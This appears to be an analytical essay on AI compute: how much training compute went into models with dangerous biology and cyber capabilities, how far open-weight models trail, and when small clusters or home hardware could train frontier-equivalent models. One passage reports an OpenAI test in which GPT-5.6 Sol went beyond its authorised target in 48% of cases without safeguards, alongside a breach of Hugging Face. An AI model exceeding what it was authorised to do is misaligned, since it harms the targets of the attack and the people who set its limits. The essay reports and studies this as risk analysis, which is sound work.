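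Anthropic's own figures show that AI contributes directly to research, but not how much. *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which Claude must make a program that trains a small model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3× in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52× in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4×. The test measures running time, so some of the gain may come from using the chip better rather than from needing fewer FLOP. In a separate project, Claude agents greatly outperformed two human researchers on an AI safety problem, but the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

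Epoch AI examined the codebase of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It found that the share of working days on which Codex collaborators merged very-high-effort code rose from about 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8% a year later, and took this as a sign that AI was helping them. Because Codex is a software product, the finding is stronger evidence about engineering than about research into training algorithms.

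Speeding up individual tasks speeds up research as a whole by a smaller factor. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that engineering is 1.6× faster but overall AI progress is 1.15× to 1.2× faster. The overall figure is lower because engineering is only part of the labour and research also needs compute for experiments.

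The compute needed depends heavily on which of these estimates is right. Whitfill and colleagues' figures imply that effective compute grew about 14× a year up to 2025, with bigger training runs contributing a factor of 4 and algorithms a factor of 3.5. If capability rises steadily with the logarithm of effective compute, doubling the pace of progress would require effective compute to grow 14², or 196×, a year. With runs still growing 4× a year, algorithms would have to contribute the other 49×. A 1.2× speed-up would raise the algorithmic factor only from 3.5 to about 6. These conversions are rough and count reinforcement learning as algorithmic progress.

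In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes METR's result as evidence that extra research labour can roughly double the pace of progress before a shortage of compute for experiments limits it, which rules out the most pessimistic views. The shortage could still limit the acceleration later, especially if much of the progress depends on scale-dependent improvements.

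## How much compute went into models with dangerous capabilities

No known amount of training compute separates safe models from dangerous ones. Developers and government institutes judge models by testing them, and developers rarely publish the compute behind the models that cause most concern. Estimates for these models range from a few times 10^25 to a few times 10^26 FLOP. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have followed within months, using slightly less than 10^25 FLOP.

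### Judgements on biology, cyberattack and AI research

Anthropic and OpenAI both sort their models into risk levels that determine which safeguards apply. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the level for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. In August OpenAI treated GPT-5 as "High" capability in biology, a level with a similar definition. Both companies called this a precaution. Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had reached the ASL-3 capability threshold, but had not shown that it had. A company may therefore apply these levels well before a model gives real help to an attacker.

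OpenAI first applied its High level for cyberattack to GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the cyber abilities of leading models since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* counts two models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, among the largest jumps it has observed.

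ExploitBench is a public test that gives a model 41 recent flaws in part of the Chrome browser and awards points for how powerful an attack it can build from each. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that Mythos Preview earned 57% of the points and GPT-5.5 earned 41%. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% for that model, which was released in September 2026. CAISI ran its own version of the test, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but the test can probably no longer distinguish between the strongest models.

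The evidence on AI research consists of measurements, not formal risk levels. According to Anthropic, METR found that Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tests can measure. On a benchmark in which AI systems try to reproduce published research results, success rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum 15 months later.

### The training compute behind them

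Neither company has published the training compute of any of these models. The best-documented Anthropic model is the slightly older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. Ethan Mollick, an academic who writes about AI, wrote in a note quoted by the software developer Willison (2025) that Anthropic had told him the model did not count as a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost some tens of millions of dollars to train. This fits Epoch AI's estimate of 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost about $46 million at 40% utilisation and $2 per H100-hour. Anthropic released the model under the lower ASL-2 level, three months before Opus 4.

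The only compute estimate for the later Opus models is an outside guess. In the discussion that backslashN started, Nesov suggested about 450 billion active parameters and 60 training tokens per active parameter. This gives 27 trillion tokens and, at six FLOP per parameter per token, 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Nesov chose these numbers partly to fit Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, so the estimate's agreement with that statement is not independent evidence.

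Developers of open-weight models publish more. DeepSeek's figures for V4-Pro, the larger V4 model, imply 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The Chinese company Z.ai reported 40 billion active parameters and 28.5 trillion training tokens for GLM-5, which implies 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Its successor, GLM-5.2, probably took slightly more if Z.ai built it on the same pretrained model.

| Date | Model | Judgement or result | Training compute | Basis |
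|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | biology: ASL-3, as a precaution | unknown | none |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | biology: High, as a precaution | less than GPT-4.5 | outside estimate |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | cyber: High | unknown | none |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | biology: ASL-3 | about 7 × 10^25 FLOP | outside guess |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | cyber: among the largest jumps; AI research: tasks of 16 hours or more | possibly above 10^26 FLOP | outside guess |
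| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | cyber: among the largest jumps | unknown | none |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro (open) | cyber: close to Opus 4.5 on short tasks | 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP | published size and data |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 (open) | cyber: close to Opus 4.6 | about 7 × 10^24 FLOP | published figures for GLM-5 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | cyber: 100% on ExploitBench | unknown | none |

Even if every figure were exact, the table would show only how much compute was enough for each capability, not the minimum needed. A company trying to build the best possible model has no reason to look for the smallest training run that would produce a dangerous one.

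The compute needed could therefore be lower than these figures suggest. This also matters for regulation. According to IT之家, Anthropic's McCandlish said that a rule based only on 10^26 FLOP could miss some capable models, and that relying on that threshold had left an incident at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside the rules. In that incident, OpenAI breached Hugging Face. OpenAI later built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when its task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and the more capable GPT-6 Astra in none. A model's behaviour can matter as much as its abilities, and training compute is an even weaker guide to behaviour than to ability.

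### How far open-weight models trail

AISI compared open and closed models on 70 short cyber tasks, ranging in difficulty from technically trained novice to expert. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier.

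The gap was wider on AISI's cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model must carry out a long attack by itself. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 computers, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading cyber model even at release. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. They also lack the active defenders of a well-protected network.

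These results put the overall lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, a newer model, six to seven months behind the closed frontier in cyber capability. According to Epoch AI, the average lag in general capability is four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

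A lag in months can hide large differences between skills. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 and three closed American models the same tests:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building attacks from known flaws (ExploitBench) | 21% | 38% | 41% | 57% |
| Difficult hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive) | 39% | 48% | 71% | 66% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 42% | 61% | 78% | 80% |
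| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91% | 91% | 96% | 93% |

The open model has almost caught up on science questions, although all four scores are so high that the test can no longer show much difference. Its score on building attacks was less than 40% of Mythos Preview's. Dangerous knowledge may therefore spread to open models sooner than the ability to carry out a difficult attack.

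There is less evidence about biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models did. It did not check whether the answers were correct, so the result measures the model's safeguards rather than its knowledge. In cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that involved building an attack step by step. Anyone who runs an open model can also remove its safeguards.

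If the compute estimates are right, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks with about a tenth of the training compute. The two companies may have differed in efficiency from the start, and Z.ai may have trained on text written by stronger models, so this doesn't mean that algorithms improved tenfold in four months. Still, the lower compute matters to anyone trying to keep a capability from spreading, whatever its cause. AISI warns that past lags do not show whether open models will reproduce the jump of April 2026.

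### Specialised biology models

Some models train on biological sequences instead of ordinary text, for tasks such as predicting a protein's shape or proposing new genetic sequences. Pilz and colleagues point out that dangerous capabilities could appear first in these specialised models, at far lower compute than in general ones. Their example is AlphaFold, a protein-structure model from Google DeepMind, which took about 10^20 FLOP to train. That is roughly 3,000 times less than GPT-3, from the same year, and a single H100 at 40% utilisation could perform that much computation in three days.

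Newer biology models are much larger. EvolutionaryScale reported using 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to train the largest version of its protein model, ESM3. The Arc Institute and its partners trained Evo 2, which has 40 billion parameters, on about 9.3 trillion DNA letters, each of which is a token. The usual formula gives 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Training would occupy about 310 H100s for 100 days for ESM3 and about 650 for Evo 2.

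| Model | What it models | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | protein structure | about 10^20 FLOP |
| ESM3, largest version | proteins | 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Evo 2, largest version | DNA | about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, for comparison | general text and code | 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP |

A biology model can do more in its own field with each FLOP because it doesn't have to learn languages, history and programming as well. This is why some rules set lower compute thresholds for models trained on biological data. Needing less compute doesn't make these models more dangerous than chatbots overall. A chatbot can explain known methods to a novice, while the output of a biological design model is of little use to someone without laboratory skills. The main concern is that design models might help people who are already skilled do more.

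The choice of data may matter more than the amount of compute. Evo 2's developers left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data so that the model would be poor at working with them. A model trained with the same compute but with those genomes included could carry a very different risk, which a FLOP count would not show. No developer or government institute has publicly rated Evo 2 or ESM3 on a scale comparable to ASL-3 or High, so concern about small training runs in biology is based on how such models work and not on test results.

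### Running a model on one graphics card

People who want to misuse a model don't need to train one if they can download it. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models that fit on a single gaming card matched the best models of any size from 6 to 12 months earlier. The card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, cost less than $2,500.

EXAONE 4.0, a model with 32 billion parameters from LG, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75%. Epoch AI cautions that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, so the lag in practical use may be somewhat longer.

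This is still the latest finding on consumer hardware in Epoch AI's list of work on open-weight models, which runs to the end of October 2026. Small models have kept improving since then, and in November 2026 Willison wrote about running the 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.8 on a laptop. If the old lag still held, a gaming card would run a model equal to Mythos Preview between October 2026 and April 2027. That is probably too early for cyberattack, because CAISI's scores show open models further behind there than on general knowledge.

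The strongest open models do not fit on such a card. GLM-5's 744 billion total parameters take up 372 gigabytes even at half a byte each, and an RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips. A small company or criminal group could rent enough of these chips for a tiny fraction of what training costs.

Being able to run a model also doesn't mean being able to train it. Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the small models in Epoch AI's comparison, took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP to train, equivalent to running 200 H100s for 100 days. Someone with one gaming card can run it only because Alibaba published the trained model.

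### How inference compute affects danger

A dangerous model may look harmless if testers stop it too soon. AISI's *More compute, more capability* raised the number of tokens models could use on each task. No model finished The Last Ones with a limit below 30 million tokens, and models solved about 8% of the short cyber tasks only with a limit of at least 10 million.

Longer tasks generally need more tokens. Across 289 tasks in cyber and software engineering, the smallest number of tokens that any model needed rose with the time a skilled person would take:

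tokens needed ∝ (human time)^k, with k between about 0.7 and 1

A model uses thousands of tokens to do work that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work, and billions for a week's work. A test with a fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones that matter most for a serious attack.

Raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the length of cyber tasks that a frontier model could complete 80% of the time from about 2 hours to 14. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that, for software tasks, task length grows as effective compute to the power of 0.454. If the same relationship held for cyber tasks, achieving this sevenfold increase through training instead would take about 70 times more effective compute. The comparison is rough because their estimate is for different tasks and a 50% success rate.

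Processing 30 million tokens takes little money or compute. Among the models AISI used for comparison, a run of 100 million tokens on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' listed prices. At the same rates, 30 million tokens would cost about $26, $14 and 36 cents. A model with 40 billion active parameters needs about 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP to process 30 million tokens, almost three million times less than GLM-5's pretraining. Epoch AI research, which Stewart (2026) summarises in *The Epoch Brief*, found that the price of a given level of performance is falling faster for AI than for any other transformative technology in history.

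A larger token budget does not make up for a weak model. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, although it could use up to 100 million tokens. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. Extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program. On a test of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. More inference compute may therefore increase the danger less in biology, where checking an idea often requires a laboratory.

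For a single attack, then, training compute is the main barrier and inference compute is a minor one. Inference compute becomes a constraint only at a large scale. If a week's work takes one copy billions of tokens, a thousand copies would need trillions.

### Access for many, new capabilities for a few

Pilz and colleagues offer a simple model of how capabilities spread. They treat training as two conversions. Hardware turns money into compute, and algorithms turn compute into performance:

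p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money invested, f_h gives the FLOP it buys, and f_a gives the performance p that those FLOP produce. Both functions improve over time, which has two effects. The access effect is that a fixed level of performance takes less investment each year, so smaller companies, then research groups and finally individuals can reach it. The performance effect is that a fixed investment buys more performance each year, so the biggest spenders reach levels that nobody has reached before.

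Leaders have raised their spending much faster than others and keep many of their methods secret, which lengthens their lead. Published weights, paid access and theft shorten it, because followers can then use a capability without paying to recreate it. The simplest version of the model leaves out these effects by assuming that everyone's spending stays constant, everyone gets the same improvements, and people can use only models they have trained themselves.

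The open-weight results suggest that followers' shortcuts currently matter more than leaders' secrecy. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute should trail by a year if the compute needed falls 10× a year, or by about two years if it falls 3× a year. GLM-5.2 appears to have used about a tenth of Opus 4.6's compute and trailed it by four to seven months in cyber. Each compute figure could be wrong by a factor of two or three, but the observed lag is short enough that a forecast based only on training efficiency would probably overestimate how long followers take to catch up.

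A leader can also lose its advantage when performance reaches a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues give the example of recognising handwritten digits, where the best models have exceeded 99% accuracy since the early 2000s and further improvement has little value. If some harmful task has a similar ceiling, a follower's model will eventually do it as well as the leader's.

### Whether the lead gives defenders enough time

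Pilz and colleagues argue that leading developers, who reach a dangerous capability first, can use it to prepare defences before others have it. For example, a company with a strong cyber model could find and fix software flaws before attackers with weaker models discover them. Leading developers also have more chips, so they can run more copies of their models than attackers can.

How much this helps depends on whether defenders can act within the lead. They have about four to seven months in cyber, according to AISI's measurements. The real window may be shorter, because it starts when someone discovers the capability, not when training ends. Pilz and colleagues warn that developers may miss dangerous capabilities if they don't test rigorously, and AISI's results on token budgets show how easily this can happen.

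Software defence can be fast because one fix protects everyone who installs it, but installation takes time, and publishing a fix can reveal the flaw. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes from six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release.

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a disagreement over whether attackers or defenders gain more from open models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during OpenAI's breach, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic, calls this overstated because a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

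The record so far is mildly encouraging. Stewart links to Epoch AI data showing that cyber incidents stayed flat after Anthropic released Fable 5. But Fable 5 is a closed model, so Anthropic can monitor its use and block people who misuse it. We can't infer much from these data about what will happen when people can download an equally capable model.

Biological attacks are harder to defend against. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. A cure must also be tested in trials and manufactured, and better models speed up those steps only partly. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until that December. That eleven-month delay is longer than the lead AISI measured in cyber, and distributing the vaccine took longer still.

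Pilz and colleagues recommend that in fields like this, governments watch for capabilities that strongly favour attackers and prepare in advance to restrict their spread. Restrictions on open-weight models would have to come before release, because a developer can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

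## When a small cluster or home computer could train a frontier-equivalent model

Keeping a dangerous model off the internet helps only until other people can train an equally capable one. Anson Ho's February 2026 review for Epoch AI describes the worry that, shortly after leading models can help novices develop biological weapons, novices will have enough compute to train such models themselves. Whether that happens in two years or twenty depends mostly on how quickly algorithms improve.

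### The calculation

Let C₀ be the training compute that a capability takes today and C₁ the compute that a small developer has. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, the developer must wait

years = ln(C₀ / C₁) / ln g.

For C₀, take 10^26 FLOP, a round figure in the range of the guesses for the best models of 2026. For C₁, take two small developers. One has eight H100s, which fit in a single server, and trains on them for a year. At 40% utilisation, that gives

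8 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.16 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 10^23 FLOP

and costs about $140,000 at $2 per chip-hour. The other has one gaming card. With an assumed peak of 2 × 10^14 FLOP per second and the same utilisation, a year's training on the card comes to about 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP. The compute needed must therefore fall 1,000-fold for the eight chips and 40,000-fold for the card.

| Fall in compute needed per year | Eight H100s | Eight newer chips for the same money | One card | One newer card for the same money |
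|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 15 years | 9.4 years | 23 years | 14 years |
| 3× | 6.3 years | 5.1 years | 9.6 years | 7.8 years |
| 6× | 3.9 years | 3.4 years | 5.9 years | 5.2 years |
| 10× | 3.0 years | 2.7 years | 4.6 years | 4.1 years |
| 16× | 2.5 years | 2.3 years | 3.8 years | 3.5 years |
| 60× | 1.7 years | 1.6 years | 2.6 years | 2.4 years |

The 1.6× rate comes from small experiments with public recipes and data, the 3× and 6× rates from statistical fits, and the 16× and 60× rates from the records of released models. Ho's best guess is 10×.

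The columns for newer chips assume that the developer buys hardware at the end of the wait. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes an Epoch AI figure of 30% a year for the improvement in FLOP per dollar, which has the same effect as multiplying g by 1.3. This shortens the wait for eight chips by more than five years at the slowest rate and by about a month at the fastest.

The finished model arrives a year after the wait ends because the run takes a year. When efficiency improves quickly, a developer can finish sooner by starting later and training for less time. If the developer can't change methods during a run, the best length is 1/ln g years, where g is the factor by which efficiency improves each year. At 10× a year, that is about five months, and the model would be finished only about two months earlier than with a year-long run.

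The starting figure matters less than the rate at which algorithmic efficiency improves. If the best models took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, the wait grows by a year if efficiency improves 3× a year, and by about half a year at 10×. Having ten times more chips shortens the wait by 2.1 years at the 3× rate and by one year at the 10× rate.

### Which rate suits which developer

The compute needed should fall fastest for a follower who can distil from a stronger model. The trend in released models, with its median of 16× a year, matches this case most closely, since many of those models probably learned from others. But the record-setting models came from companies such as Alibaba, which have large staffs and far more than eight chips. A developer who cuts compute several-fold by using a teacher model also can't repeat much of that saving the next year unless better teachers or better ways of using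 them keep appearing.

The experiments in *pretraining progress is mostly data* best fit a newcomer who has access only to published methods and data. Patel and Han's estimate of 1.57× a year is probably too low for larger runs, because some improvements help only at larger scales than they tested, and they left out better tokenisers, synthetic data and text written by experts. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, from a team at MIT, extrapolates a gain of about 2.1× a year from 2012 to 2023 for developers whose budgets grew with the frontier. At 2× a year, the newcomer with eight H100s would wait ten years.

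Ho's 10× a year is probably the best available figure for a leading laboratory with secret methods. Such a laboratory has no reason to train on eight chips, so its rate affects small developers only if the methods become public, which would suddenly reduce the compute those developers need. If secret methods improve 10× a year and public ones 1.6×, the gap grows to 39-fold in two years, and one leak could close it.

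### Why the rate may not hold

The formula assumes that g stays the same for the whole wait, which we can test with GPT-3. OpenAI published GPT-3 in mid-2020, and training it took 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP. If the compute needed to match it had fallen 10× a year since then, eight H100s could have trained an equal model in about four minutes by January 2026. That month, Karpathy's nanochat run needed three hours on the same hardware to match GPT-2, a much weaker model, so the compute needed to match GPT-3 can't have fallen that fast. At 3× a year, training a GPT-3 equivalent would take about two and a half days, which is at least believable.

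Ho also cites a comparison between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI that took about the same training compute but does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Judging by how scores rose with compute among older GPT models, algorithmic efficiency improved by 2× to 5× a year.

Progress may have sped up recently, as Ho suspects, in which case estimates based on old targets would understate the current rate. Or the compute needed to match a model may fall quickly just after its release, as followers remove the leader's inefficiencies and copy its outputs, and more slowly after that. The record of released models covers less than three years, which is too short to show which explanation is right.

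Scale dependence also lengthens the wait for small developers. Suppose a laboratory invents a method that saves a factor of 1,000 on a run of 10^28 FLOP, and the saving shrinks 2.4-fold for each tenfold cut in compute, as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM does. For a model that takes 10^26 FLOP with today's methods, the new method would save a factor of only 40. A small developer would still need 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which would take 25 years on eight H100s. This is a severe case, because few known improvements depend on scale that strongly. But many improvements in model design would still do little for a developer with eight chips, because their main value, according to Patel and Han, was to make very large runs possible by keeping training stable and memory use manageable.

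Small developers can already reduce training compute by training a larger model on less data. According to Patel and Han, companies train frontier models on up to 100 times more data than is compute-optimal for their size, because a smaller model is cheaper to run for millions of customers. With both exponents in Hoffmann's loss formula set to about 0.35, this takes roughly five times as much training compute as necessary. A developer who doesn't care about running costs could avoid using that extra compute, which would save about a year and a half of waiting for algorithmic progress at 3× a year, but the model would need about four times as many parameters.

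Those parameters have to fit in memory, and ordinary training uses about 16 bytes for each one to store the parameter itself, its latest correction and the optimiser's running averages. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes in total, enough for about 40 billion parameters, while a gaming card with 32 gigabytes has room for 2 billion. That is too few even for a training run of 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, where the best size at Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is 4.6 billion. Developers can move some of the data to ordinary computer memory, which slows training, or store it less precisely, which can harm training. Mixture-of-experts designs save a lot of compute but need more memory, because every expert has to be stored whether or not a token uses it. Small models also hold fewer facts, so knowledge would probably be the hardest part of a frontier model to match.

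Data is another constraint. Filtered web collections are free, but further gains need new text, and generating it takes compute. An open model with 40 billion active parameters needs about 8 × 10^21 FLOP to write 100 billion tokens, which would take the eight H100s about a month and the card more than three years.

C₀ and C₁ count only the final run, and a developer who has to find good settings by trial and error will use more compute. At 3× a year, the wait grows by 7.6 months if experiments take as much compute as the final run, and by 2.1 years if they take nine times as much. A developer who copies a published recipe exactly can avoid most of these experiments, but few companies publish their full post-training recipe.

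Most of these corrections push the date later, so three years for eight H100s looks early. Four to six years, the range for rates of 3× to 6×, seems more reasonable for someone with a teacher model, and about a decade for someone without one. A single card would take several years longer in either case.

### A target that moves

All these waits are for models equal to the best of late 2026. If the compute needed to train one falls 10× a year, a gaming card will be able to do it after a wait of 4.6 years, but its owner will still be behind the frontier, whether or not the largest training runs grow. If those runs grow 4× a year, they will reach 6 × 10^28 FLOP by then, over 20 million times what the card can do in a year. If they stay at 10^26 FLOP, they will still be 40,000 times what the card can do in a year.

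Steven Byrnes argues in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) that whether an AI could help make a pandemic depends on how capable it is, not on how far ahead the best model is. Some people are reassured that the leaders could use their stronger models to protect everyone else, but Byrnes replies that they may not do so. He compares this to gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous and still hasn't been banned, even though there are plenty of capable people and powerful institutions.

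### What the brain suggests

None of this tells us how low the requirement could go. The usual evidence is the human brain, a working example of general intelligence.

Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, consulted more than 30 experts on how fast a computer would have to be to do everything the brain does. Carlsmith's preferred method counts the signals, called spikes, that pass between neurons through synapses. The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each carries about 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, for a total of 10^13 to 10^15 per second. At 1 to 100 FLOP for each, that comes to 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. Carlsmith thinks this would also cover the computation that determines when neurons fire, and probably learning.

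Another method starts from the retina, the part of the eye that does the first stage of visual processing, and scales up to the whole brain. Its estimates range from 10^12 to 10^20, depending on how much computation one thinks the retina does.

Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at less than 10%. An H100 reaches 10^15 at its peak. Because Carlsmith estimates how much compute would be enough, the true minimum could be lower. He compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many are enough to cross the river but not how few would do.

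Ajeya Cotra, who drew on Carlsmith's work for a well-known forecast of AI progress, turned the speed into an amount of training. Growing up takes about 10^9 seconds, or 32 years, so

10^15 FLOP per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP.

Cotra's "lifetime anchor", one of several that the forecast combined, is the computation a human brain does from birth to adulthood. It is about 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the 10^26 FLOP assumed for today's frontier. Eight H100s would need ten years to do that much computation, and the gaming card would need 400. That much compute isn't enough to produce a human-level learner with current methods, since Alibaba used more to train Qwen3-8B. The brain's example does suggest that a much better learning algorithm is possible, though people and language models have different skills. People learn from far fewer words than a language model does, but nobody has a frontier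 model's breadth of knowledge.

### Was the brain's head start free?

The lifetime figure leaves out evolution. On one view, a newborn's brain contains so much inherited fine-tuning that it resembles a learning algorithm already trained on millions of lifetimes. At 10^24 FLOP each, even a million lifetimes would come to 10^30 FLOP, ten thousand times the training compute assumed for a frontier model today.

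Byrnes disputes this in *Foom & Doom 1*, arguing that the human genome is too small to hold a complicated brain design, that little evolution separates us from chimpanzees, and that the same brain later invented farming, science and rockets, none of which our ancestors needed. The cortex, the outer layer that does most of our thinking, consists of about 100 million similar units. Byrnes thinks it is one general learning algorithm that starts out nearly blank, with a few settings that a small team could find by trial and error.

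The small size of the genome is good evidence against large amounts of inherited knowledge. It is weaker evidence that evolution's contribution would take little compute to reproduce, because even a short algorithm can take a very long search to find. But once someone finds the algorithm, everyone who learns of it can skip the search. Evolution's contribution therefore matters more for predicting when someone will find such an algorithm than for estimating how much compute it would take to train a model with it.

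People also need puzzlingly little training compared with AI. Raising an engineer to the age of 20 takes about 20 times as much brain activity as a year of the engineer's work. Byrnes cites an estimate by Holden Karnofsky that the same ratio for AI could be several hundred million. One explanation is that the brain is very large for the amount it gets to learn. A large network learns more from each example, and by Chinchilla's rule the brain's ideal training would last millions of years, far longer than a human lifetime. Byrnes thinks this explains part of the difference and suspects that the cortex also learns in a different way.

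### The case for a home computer

Byrnes expects AI that works more like the brain to replace language models, and thinks that one gaming card could then be enough both to train a human-level system from scratch and to run it. Training would take a thousandth of the compute that language models took in 2022. Google's PaLM, one of the largest that year, has 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens, which implies 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. A thousandth of that is 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, which the card could perform in a year.

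Byrnes starts from the same counts as Carlsmith but chooses lower values at each step, with at most 10^14 spikes through synapses per second and 1 FLOP for each. Byrnes then cuts the result by perhaps another factor of 100, because a program written to do what the brain does should need much less computation than a simulation of neurons. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers far faster directly than by simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator that is multiplying them.

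These choices make an enormous difference to the cost of a childhood:

| Assumption | FLOP per second | Length of training | Training compute | Eight H100s | One card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High end of Carlsmith's range | 10^17 | 32 years | 10^26 FLOP | 1,000 years | 40,000 years |
| Carlsmith's central figure | 10^15 | 32 years | 10^24 FLOP | 10 years | 400 years |
| Byrnes's upper bound | 10^14 | 20 years | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | 7.5 months | 25 years |
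| Byrnes's bound cut by 100 | 10^12 | 20 years | 6 × 10^20 FLOP | 2 days | 3 months |

Training is easily feasible on one card only in the last row, and Byrnes says he offers no justification for the factor of 100. The claim that one card could run such a system is easier to defend, and Byrnes gave it a 75% chance of being true for an RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022.

Memory is the other weak point. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores no more than 10 gigabytes, which would fit on the card. After a reader brought up Kim Peek, who was said to have memorised at least 9,000 books, Byrnes raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, more than the card can hold, but kept the headline estimate. Jacob Cannell, who has also written on the brain and computing, thinks training would take about 1,000 graphics cards because of memory. A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for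 AGI* added that these cards reach their peak speed only when multiplying full tables of numbers. Few of the brain's synapses are active at any moment, so a card would run well below its peak speed on a network that worked the same way.

Byrnes concedes that sudden, very profitable breakthroughs are rare, but argues that this algorithm could have gone undiscovered because some simple ideas take a long time to find. For example, confusion about causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from mere correlations, lasted for decades before Judea Pearl and others worked out a simple framework. Byrnes also expects language models to remain ordinary research tools, like a search engine. But OpenAI and Anthropic already use them for much of their research, which makes it more likely that the models will help researchers find the next breakthrough.

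Nobody can predict when such a discovery might come. Byrnes guessed 5 to 25 years for human-level AI of this kind, adding "but who knows really". The projection from past rates can't account for such a discovery, because those rates describe improvements to language models. If Byrnes is right, the compute needed would stay high and then drop within two years to an amount that tens of thousands of people could afford.

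### How far software could improve

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) tries to estimate the total room for improvement. It also uses 10^24 FLOP for a human lifetime, and compares this with a future model trained on 10^29 FLOP. By that comparison, human learning is 100,000 times more efficient.

Davidson and colleagues then estimate that computers could improve on the efficiency of human learning by a further 4 to 12 orders of magnitude, because people spend little of their lives in focused study, could learn from much better material, and have brains that must also satisfy biological limits. This brings the total gain to 9 to 17 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 13. Starting from 10^26 FLOP, the gap to human learning is only two orders of magnitude, so the same method gives a total of 6 to 14.

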